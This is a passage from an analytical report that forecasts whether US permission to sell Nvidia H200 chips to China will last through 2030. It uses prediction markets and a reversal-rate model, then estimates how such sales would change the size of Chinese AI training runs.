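Other forecasts concern further loosening. They include Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?*, Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* and Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*. They are better evidence about the prospects for Blackwell sales than about whether H200 sales will last.

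| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearMarket, for Kalshi | "Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?" | 3 June 2026 | 65% |
| Prediction Hunt | AI chip export licensing, under "Which bills will become law in 2026?" | May 2026 | 29% |
| Manifold | "Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China by April 1, 2027?" | May 2026 | 24% |
| Orrery, for Polymarket | "Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?" (deadline 22 May 2026) | 18 May 2026 | 10% |
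| Metaculus | Whether the US would let Nvidia sell China any chips "better than the H200" before 14 March 2026 | – | Resolved No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | "new or expanded export controls on advanced AI chips", cloud access or model weights, May to December 2025 | Final forecast, 2025 | 5% |
| Manifold | "NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?" | Summer 2025 | 10% |

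Heavier trading would not necessarily solve the problem. A few hours before Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, traders put the odds of his return at 11 percent, and more than $11 million had been traded across three related contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*). This does not prove that the price was wrong, since events with an 11 percent chance happen about one time in nine. But a few people made the decision in private, leaving outsiders with little information, and H200 sales could be decided the same way.

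Analysts have also published scenarios. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, examines sales of a cut-down Blackwell chip. Its authors compared nine export strategies, according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors* presents European views on four possible technology-transfer regimes in 2029. These scenarios help a forecaster decide which futures to consider, but the forecaster still needs a probability for each.

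### A model with two rates

Suppose the policy is always either open or closed. The reversal rate, h, is the yearly rate at which an open policy closes, and the reopening rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a closed one opens. In the simplest version both rates are constant, so an open policy that has lasted three years is as likely to close in the next year as one that began last week. A rate above 1 means the average wait for a change is less than a year.

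Take h = 0.8 and r = 0.5 as an illustration. The chance of a closure in any one month is about 0.8 ÷ 12, or 6.7 percent, so the chance of getting through 48 months without one is 0.933⁴⁸, or 3.6 percent. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps gives the exact formula for uninterrupted access over T years:

exp(−hT) = exp(−0.8 × 4) ≈ 4%

An open period lasts an average of 1/h years, which is 1.25 years here, and a closed one lasts an average of 1/r years, which is 2 years here. Over the long run, the policy is therefore open for a share r/(h + r) of the time, or 38 percent (1.25 of every 3.25 years).

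For a policy that is open now, the chance that it is open T years later is:

r/(h + r) + [h/(h + r)] × exp(−(h + r)T)

The first term is the long-run share of time that the policy is open. The second is the added probability from starting open, which fades with time. By the end of the four years it is only 0.3 percentage points, so the chance that the policy is open then is about 39 percent. Because the added probability is larger early on, the policy is open for 50 percent of the four years on average.

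If the policy starts closed, the chance that it is open at the end barely changes, to 38 percent. But the expected share of time it is open falls from 50 to 31 percent, a loss of about nine months of access.

### Rates from the record so far

The estimate of each rate is the number of policy changes divided by the time during which they could have happened. That time is the combined total for which the two Nvidia chips have been legally open or closed to China. The H20 was open for 17 months, closed for three and has been open for almost 17 since. The H200's class was closed for 38 months and has been open for 12. There was one closing in 3.8 years of open time and two openings in 3.4 years of closed time, so the closing rate h is 0.26 per year and the opening rate r is 0.58 per year.

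Counting only from January 2025, when Trump returned to office, raises h to 0.38 and r to 1.75. There is some reason to expect faster changes under this administration. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, says it lacks a well-coordinated technology policy and is pursuing both containment and deal-making. In January 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology found "mixed signals" about the administration's aims.

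Those rates leave out Nvidia's halt because US policy did not change. If the measure is instead substantial deliveries by Nvidia, there have been two closings (April 2025 and November 2026) in about 1.7 years of open time, and one opening in about 1.35 years of closed time. The closing rate h is then 1.17 per year, the opening rate r is 0.74 per year, and the starting state is closed.

| Basis | h | r | Start | Unbroken for four years | Open at the end | Share of time open |
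|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.80 | 0.50 | Open | 4% | 39% | 50% |
| Illustration | 0.80 | 0.50 | Closed | 0% | 38% | 31% |
| US policy since October 2022 | 0.26 | 0.58 | Open | 35% | 70% | 78% |
| US policy since January 2025 | 0.38 | 1.75 | Open | 22% | 82% | 84% |
| Nvidia's deliveries | 1.17 | 0.74 | Open | 1% | 39% | 47% |
| Nvidia's deliveries | 1.17 | 0.74 | Closed | 0% | 39% | 34% |

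Counting Nvidia's halt therefore changes the estimate far more than the choice of starting date does, cutting the expected share of time open from about 80 percent to about a third.

The figures are less precise than they look, because one or two events are consistent with a wide range of rates. For US policy since 2022, the 90 percent range is about 0.01 to 1.3 for h and 0.1 to 1.8 for r. The chance of four unbroken years is 96 percent if h is 0.01 and less than 1 percent if h is 1.3. For deliveries, the 90 percent range is 0.2 to 3.7 for h and 0.04 to 3.5 for r.

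Because h is uncertain, a forecaster who picks one middling rate will usually underestimate the chance of unbroken access. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.5. The average is 0.8, as in the illustration, but the chance of four unbroken years is 34 percent instead of 4 percent. Nearly all of that 34 percent comes from the possibility that h is 0.1, which would make the policy much more stable than it looks.

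### What constant rates miss

If BIS closes sales, it can reopen them within days, but it cannot repeal a law. A statutory ban on the H200 would therefore lower the reopening rate, r. If r fell from 0.58 to 0.15, closures would last almost seven years on average, and the chance that US policy is open at the end of 2030 would fall from 70 to 49 percent. The chance of unbroken access would stay at 35 percent, because r matters only after a closure. Seven years may be an underestimate, since Congress kept its 1998 satellite law for 14. The measures that Congress is now considering would have this effect mainly on Blackwell, because the H200 would remain eligible for licences.

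Changes will also probably cluster around January 2027, when the new Congress meets, and January 2029, when the next president takes office. A constant h of 0.26 implies a 23 percent chance of closure in every year that begins with the policy open, but the true risk is probably lower in 2028 than in 2029, when new officials will review the policies they inherited.

Formal reversal and de facto closure also tend to share causes. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that US policy is open on a given day and a 50 percent chance that Beijing and the companies are willing to trade. If the two were independent, chips would flow 30 percent of the time. But a good trade relationship encourages both, so the chance that Beijing and the companies are willing might be 60 percent when US policy is open and 35 percent when it is closed. That chance is still 50 percent overall, but chips would flow 36 percent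 of the time.

The connection can also work the other way, because Beijing's import limits leave the United States with less to lose from a ban. The connection is probably positive overall but too uncertain to justify a large correction.

### If the defence bill measures pass, and if they fail

The probabilities in this section are the author's judgement. They start from an 80 percent chance that the three chip measures in the NDAA become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. That figure is high because, as Faisal reports, every lawmaker whose approval was needed has agreed to include them. The remaining 20 percent covers the chance that the measures are removed late, as the GAIN AI Act was, or that the bill is vetoed or delayed past the deadline.

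If the measures pass and keep the April draft's freeze on new H200 licences, the freeze would count as a formal reversal. The chance that the final text will include it is about 30 percent, since the sponsors softened other parts of the bill and recent summaries do not mention the freeze. The table gives the chance of a formal reversal in each year if none has happened before.

| Year | Measures enacted without a freeze | Measures not enacted |
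|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| At some point by the end of 2030 | 43% | 51% |

The figures for 2027 and 2028 are lower than the historical rate because a reversal would probably need Trump's consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. In November his officials tightened the rules on rentals but did not change those on the H200. The risk is still substantial, because Trump reportedly three times approved action to curb Nvidia's China sales, and the investigation of the company will continue.

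Passing the measures should reduce that risk. Republicans could say they had already acted, and the law would allow BIS to license H200 sales. Senator Jim Banks's office presents the bill as building on the January rule, which makes it harder for the bill's supporters to call that rule a mistake straight away. If the measures fail, Democratic leaders will have good reason to put a stricter version in the defence bill due at the end of 2027.

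For 2029, the estimate gives each party an even chance of winning the presidency. A Democratic president would have about a 30 percent chance of reversing the policy that year and a Republican about 10 percent, which averages to 20 percent. The risk falls in 2030 because the H200 will be seven years old and officials may see little point in banning it.

If the measures pass, the possible freeze raises the chance of a formal reversal from 43 to about 60 percent. Publication of the final text should settle within days whether it includes a freeze. If it does, reversal would be certain once the bill became law, though probably brief; otherwise, the estimate assuming passage would return to 43 percent.

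The next table combines these estimates, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. It assumes an 80 percent chance that any freeze ends during 2027 and a 15 percent chance that officials or Congress undo a later reversal before the end of 2030.

| Outcome | Measures enacted | Measures not enacted | Combined (80/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reversal at some point by the end of 2030 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
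| H200-level sales legally open on 31 December 2030 | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Substantial deliveries under way on that date | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected share of 2027–2030 with substantial deliveries | 30% | 35% | 30% |

There can be a 60 percent chance of a formal reversal at some point through 2030 and also a 60 percent chance that sales are open at the end of that year, because a freeze might last only a few months.

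The delivery estimates assume that, while US policy is open, chips reach China in substantial numbers 40 percent of the time if the measures pass and 50 percent if they fail. Since July 2025 the figure for Nvidia has been 22 percent. A higher figure seems reasonable because Beijing began to admit some H200s in July 2026, AMD can also sell, and Huang, who campaigned for the sales, is back at Nvidia. Growing Chinese production is a reason not to assume more than 50 percent. The figure is lower if the measures pass because the Chip Security Act could require location tracking, which would give Beijing another reason to refuse the chips.

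### Twenty months under one president

The most serious objection to these estimates is that every formal change since April 2025 came from one administration. Trump announced the H200 sales himself, tied some chip decisions to trade talks and could change his mind in a day. His successor may work differently. Biden left Huawei's licences alone for more than three years, and a successor with the same approach could leave the H200 rule in place through 2030 without defending it. More data from 2025 and 2026 would not help, because it would still cover only Trump's decisions.

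The objection is strongest for 2029 and 2030. The first 24 of the 48 months fall within Trump's term, so the recent record is relevant to them, though thin. The yearly estimates imply a 42 percent chance of a formal reversal, including a possible freeze, by the end of 2028.

For the two years after that, a forecaster can test a wide range of assumptions instead of relying on the record. If the chance of a reversal in 2029 or 2030 is 10 percent, the total probability by the end of 2030 is 48 percent, and if the chance is 60 percent, the total is 77 percent. The estimates above imply a 28 percent chance for those two years. A forecaster who knows nothing about the next president should therefore treat the overall estimate of 60 percent as the middle of a range from about 50 to 75 percent.

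The gap between US policy and deliveries depends less on who is president. Beijing would still control imports, and Nvidia could still decline to sell. BIS will also keep its power to revoke licences without notice under any successor, so a long stable period under the next president would not make Chinese buyers' access secure.

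## How the probabilities change projections of Chinese training runs

The size of the largest model a Chinese company could train in 2030 depends on both the chance that chip sales are open and the number of chips China imports while they are. The number of chips matters more. If China imports H200s at about the rate Beijing was willing to allow in 2026, open sales would make the largest Chinese training run of 2030 only about a fifth larger, while importing two million H200s a year would triple it.

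### From chips to run size

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

run size = chips × operations per second × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. The United States licensed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, James reported. If one company ran that many at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run would be:

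100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is almost three times the size of the trillion-parameter run in the earlier example.

Export policy directly affects only the number and type of chips, and developers can change the other terms in the estimate. For example, training entirely with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could double the total to 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Two forecasts can therefore differ by a factor of two even if they assume the same export policy.

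A company short of chips can also get more compute by training for longer. The research group Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that, on this trend, runs will last a full year around 2029, with a 90 percent range of 2026 to 2036. A year on 100,000 H200s would give about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, so a company that already trains for a year probably can't get more compute this way.

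### What Nvidia's sales amounted to

Reuters put the price of an H200 at around $27,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reports that Nvidia expected to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight, or roughly $27,000 a chip at seven yuan to the dollar.

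At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 would amount to about 89,000 H200s. If one company owned them all, it could complete a training run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But several companies share them, and those that received about 10,000 each could complete a run of only 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

Prices outside the official channel suggest that buyers wanted many more H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Low sales in 2026 therefore reflect limited supply much more than a lack of interest.

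### Why the date of a reversal matters

A reversal stops new deliveries but leaves the chips already in Chinese data centres. Companies train on this accumulated stock, so forecasters have to add up several years of deliveries and subtract the chips that have worn out or moved to other work.

Suppose China receives 200,000 H200s a year from January 2027, spread evenly through each year. The table shows how many would still be available for training at the end of 2030 if sales stopped at the end of 2027, at the end of 2029 or not at all. It leaves out chips delivered before 2027.

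| Ageing assumption | Sales stop at end of 2027 | Sales stop at end of 2029 | Sales never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips drop out | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| 15 percent of the remaining chips drop out each year | 113,000 | 403,000 | 588,000 |
| Every chip drops out after three years | 0 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

If 15 percent of chips drop out of use each year, two more years of sales would leave China with more than three and a half times as many usable chips. A single 100-day training run using all of them would grow from 3.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

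The date of a reversal can matter as much as its probability. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a reversal at the end of 2027, and sales otherwise continue. The expected stock at the end of 2030 is then about 303,000 chips. Moving the possible reversal to the end of 2029 raises the expected stock to 477,000. Keeping the 2027 date but lowering the chance of a reversal from 60 to 23 percent would have the same effect.

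It is uncertain how quickly projections should assume chips age. Companies have trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). At that rate, American companies would stop training leading models on the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, around 2028. Chinese companies may use it for longer because their alternatives are weaker. Huawei does not plan to sell a chip with more processing power than the H200 until the end of 2027, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

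Even a chip that still works becomes less important relative to newer sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued, a batch of H200s equal to 1 percent of the computing power sold in one quarter would equal only 0.16 percent of the computing power sold in a quarter two years later.

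### Published projections

Analysts published the most relevant projections in December 2025, around the time Trump announced the H200 sales. These projections are mostly of total computing power, which a forecaster must convert into the size of training runs.

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He also used a generous estimate of Huawei's output, 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, to avoid exaggerating the effect of exports. Even so, China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029.

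If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the 2026 exports equally, each would receive 750,000 H200s. McGuire compares that with xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which then had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. By the formula above, a company that used all 750,000 for a single training run could complete 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared nine export scenarios by the ratio of American to Chinese computing power made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because they depend on whether American companies can use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips perform and H200s do not. IFP also assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies and that some smuggling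 of Blackwell chips would continue.

The same institute's study of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, estimated the American lead at 31 times with no exports or smuggling and less than 4 times with B30A sales. Its most aggressive scenario, which also included comparable chips from other American companies, put China 1.1 times ahead.

Epoch AI instead estimated how many chips China could make itself. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one Nvidia H100. An H200 also counts as one, because it differs from the H100 mainly in memory. Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside a chip's processor. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could reach about 1 million a year by 2028. In an optimistic scenario for memory production, it could make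 12 to 18 million in 2030.

| Projection | Access assumed | Main result | Probabilities for policy scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 3 million H200s in 2026, 4.5 million in 2027 | More computing power in 2026 than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 | No |
| IFP, H200 | Nine scenarios, from no exports to unlimited sales | American lead of 21–49 times if closed, 1.2–6.7 times if unlimited | No |
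| IFP, B30A | No exports, or sales of cut-down Blackwell chips | American lead of 31 times if closed, under 4 times if open | No |
| Epoch AI | No imported AI chips counted | Huawei output of about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 | No; ranges for production only |

The first two H200 projections greatly overestimated what China would receive in 2026. McGuire projected 3 million chips, about 34 times the 89,000 implied by Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales at $27,000 each. He had called Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". IFP expected strong purchases partly because China had not restricted the H200. Both wrote before Beijing limited H200 imports.

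They also wrote before BIS's January rule capped exports to China at half of a chip's American shipments. Under that cap, McGuire's 7.5 million H200s over two years would require shipments of 15 million in the United States, more than three times the number of AI chips of all kinds that Nvidia made in 2025. His scenario still shows what unlimited access could mean, but the rule does not allow that access.

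### Mean, geometric mean and median

A forecaster who wants one figure has to combine the open and closed scenarios. Take an illustrative case in which the largest Chinese run of 2030 is 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if access is closed and 4 × 10²⁷ if it is open. The scenario weight on open access, the probability given to that future, is 30 percent. In units of 10²⁷ FLOP:

- The mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9.
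- The geometric mean is 1^0.7 × 4^0.3 ≈ 1.5.
- The median is 1, because more than half the probability lies on the closed scenario.

The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so a doubling counts as much as a halving. It suits run sizes, which forecasters usually plot on a log scale. The arithmetic mean is better for estimating expected totals, such as electricity use, because a small chance of a very large run can account for much of the total.

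| Weight on open access | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 49% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 51% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4 |

As the probability rises from 49 to 51 percent, the median quadruples while the mean rises by about 2 percent. Two forecasters who almost agree about policy could therefore publish very different medians. The median stays the same between 51 and 90 percent, so forecasters who disagree widely could also publish the same median.

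Including intermediate outcomes makes the median jump less when the probabilities change slightly. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a run of 1, a 25 percent chance that sales continue until 2029 and allow a run of 2.5, and a 35 percent chance of a run of 4. The median run is then 2.5 and the mean is 2.4. A forecast with several closure dates is also more realistic.

### The same calculation with published inputs

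The open and closed figures above are invented. Published estimates can replace them, though a few assumptions remain:

- Chinese factories supply 1 million H100-equivalents a year from January 2027, close to Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei in 2026 and 2028.
- The largest run starts on 1 July 2030 and lasts 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.
- The leading company has a quarter of the chips, as in McGuire's four-way split.
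- It uses a third of them for this run.

The last assumption is a guess, but some discount is needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

By July 2030, Chinese factories would have supplied 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The leading company would use about 292,000 of them for the run. With no H200 imports, the run would reach 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which happens to match the illustrative figure.

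For open access, the table uses three yearly flows of H200s. The lowest is the total that Beijing was reportedly ready to approve in July 2026, treated here as a yearly limit. The middle is IFP's estimate, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, that China would buy more than 2 million chips a year if exports were unrestricted. The highest is McGuire's figure for 2027. Open access has a weight of 30 percent because the earlier estimates imply substantial deliveries for that share of 2027–2030. Run sizes are in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

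| H200s a year while open | Closed | Open | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 million | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 million | 1.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

At 200,000 chips a year, the projection changes little whether it uses the mean or the median, and it depends little on the probability of open access. Doubling that probability to 60 percent would raise the mean by only about 6 percent. At 2 million chips a year, the same change would raise the mean from 1.6 to 2.2 and the median from 1.0 to 3.0.

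A forecaster could easily make that change by mistake if they used the 60 percent chance that H200 sales are *legally* open at the end of 2030. Training runs need delivered chips, so the 30 percent chance of deliveries is the better weight.

The expected share of time that exports are open is enough to calculate the mean size of a training run, ignoring chip ageing, but the median depends on the chance of each possible length of access. At 2 million chips a year, if China received chips for exactly 30 percent of the period in every possible future, the mean and median would both be 1.6. If there were instead a 30 percent chance of continuous deliveries and a 70 percent chance of none, the mean would still be 1.6 but the median would be 1.0.

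The table's lowest flow is the most realistic under present rules. At 2 million a year, China would import 7 million H200s by July 2030, and Nvidia would have to ship 14 million to American users by then to stay within the cap. Flows that large would probably require both a looser US rule and Beijing's consent.

McGuire reports that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, tripling a run's computing power equals about nine months of growth, while a 20 percent increase equals less than two months. In either case, the gap between Chinese runs and those of the leading companies could still be very large. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

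### What could shrink or enlarge the effect

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It starts from 2 million H200s a year, because the effects would be hard to see at 200,000. The last column shows how much larger the run is with open access than with closed access.

| Assumption | Closed (10²⁷ FLOP) | Open (10²⁷ FLOP) | Increase from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 2 million H200s a year | 1.0 | 3.0 | 200% |
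| 200,000 H200s a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 4.5 million H200s a year | 1.0 | 5.5 | 450% |
| Chinese factories make 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 78% |
| Chinese chips deliver three quarters of their rated speed | 0.7 | 2.7 | 267% |
| China smuggles 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, only if closed | 1.2 | 3.0 | 150% |
| China rents 670,000 H100-equivalents in either case | 1.2 | 3.2 | 168% |
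| China rents 9 million H100-equivalents in either case | 3.6 | 5.6 | 56% |
| The leading company gets half of all Chinese chips if closed | 2.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 600,000 H200s arrive before sales close | 1.2 | 3.0 | 156% |

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese chip production would greatly reduce the value of American chips, but most of that output would come late in the period. Half of 2030's production is counted as available by July in the table. If memory factories expanded a year late, the leading company would be much closer to the starting case.

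Output figures also overstate what Chinese chips can do in training. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated processing power is about 80 percent as high. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

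A small number of H200s could be more valuable if companies reserve them for training. AsiaOne reported that Beijing wanted companies to train on H200s and run finished models on Chinese chips. If the leading company used all its H200s but only a third of its Chinese chips for its largest run, imports of 200,000 H200s a year would increase the size of that run by 60 percent instead of 20 percent. The 60 percent figure is an upper limit because the company also needs good chips for experiments.

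Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total, or roughly 200,000 a year since the first controls. The route is probably still open. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling.

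Smuggling is likely to fall when legal sales open, because buyers can get similar chips without the risk. That drop would offset some of the legal sales and so narrow the gap between the two scenarios. IFP expects some smuggling to continue even with H200 sales, because Chinese companies would still want Blackwell chips.

Rentals are much harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and says nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know the true figure. The upper end looks too high given the estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* of all the computing power available to China, including Western cloud services. Counting the supply of chips gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimating the demand from Chinese AI work gave 2.8 million. The close agreement is less reassuring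 than it looks, because the demand estimate relies heavily on guesswork.

The November rule on remote access should reduce rentals. If officials enforce it well, a forecaster should use a figure near the bottom of the range for 2030, and direct imports would matter more.

If many companies share the chips, the national total is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimated that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips. Together they would match the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, as planned for mid-2026, but the commenter thought Huawei was more likely to sell them in smaller lots. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

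Beijing could respond to a closure by concentrating chips in one company. In the table, raising the leading company's share of Chinese chips from a quarter to half doubles the size of the closed run and removes most of the advantage of open access. The company could spread the chips across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have done to train large models. But other Chinese companies would lose chips they need to serve customers, so Beijing would probably do this only if it gave one very large model priority over the rest of the industry.

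Buyers who expect export controls to tighten again have reason to order early. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. It therefore delayed much of the effect of the controls by about two years.

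The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could have a similar effect. If 600,000 of them entered the mainland before sales ended, they would equal three years of imports at 200,000 a year. Beijing's limits make such a purchase harder, and Nvidia's demand for full payment in advance makes it riskier for buyers.

Orders are a poor guide to how much Chinese companies stockpile. At the start of 2026 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, but Nvidia may deliver only 5 to 10 percent of them (Stan 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Companies that expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need.

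Of these assumptions, the number of H200s delivered each year while sales are open changes the effect of access most. The increase ranges from 20 to 450 percent across the published delivery figures. Changing any one of the assumptions about Chinese production, rentals or concentration can reduce the starting increase of 200 percent to between 50 and 80 percent, which is still larger than the effect of access at 200,000 chips a year.
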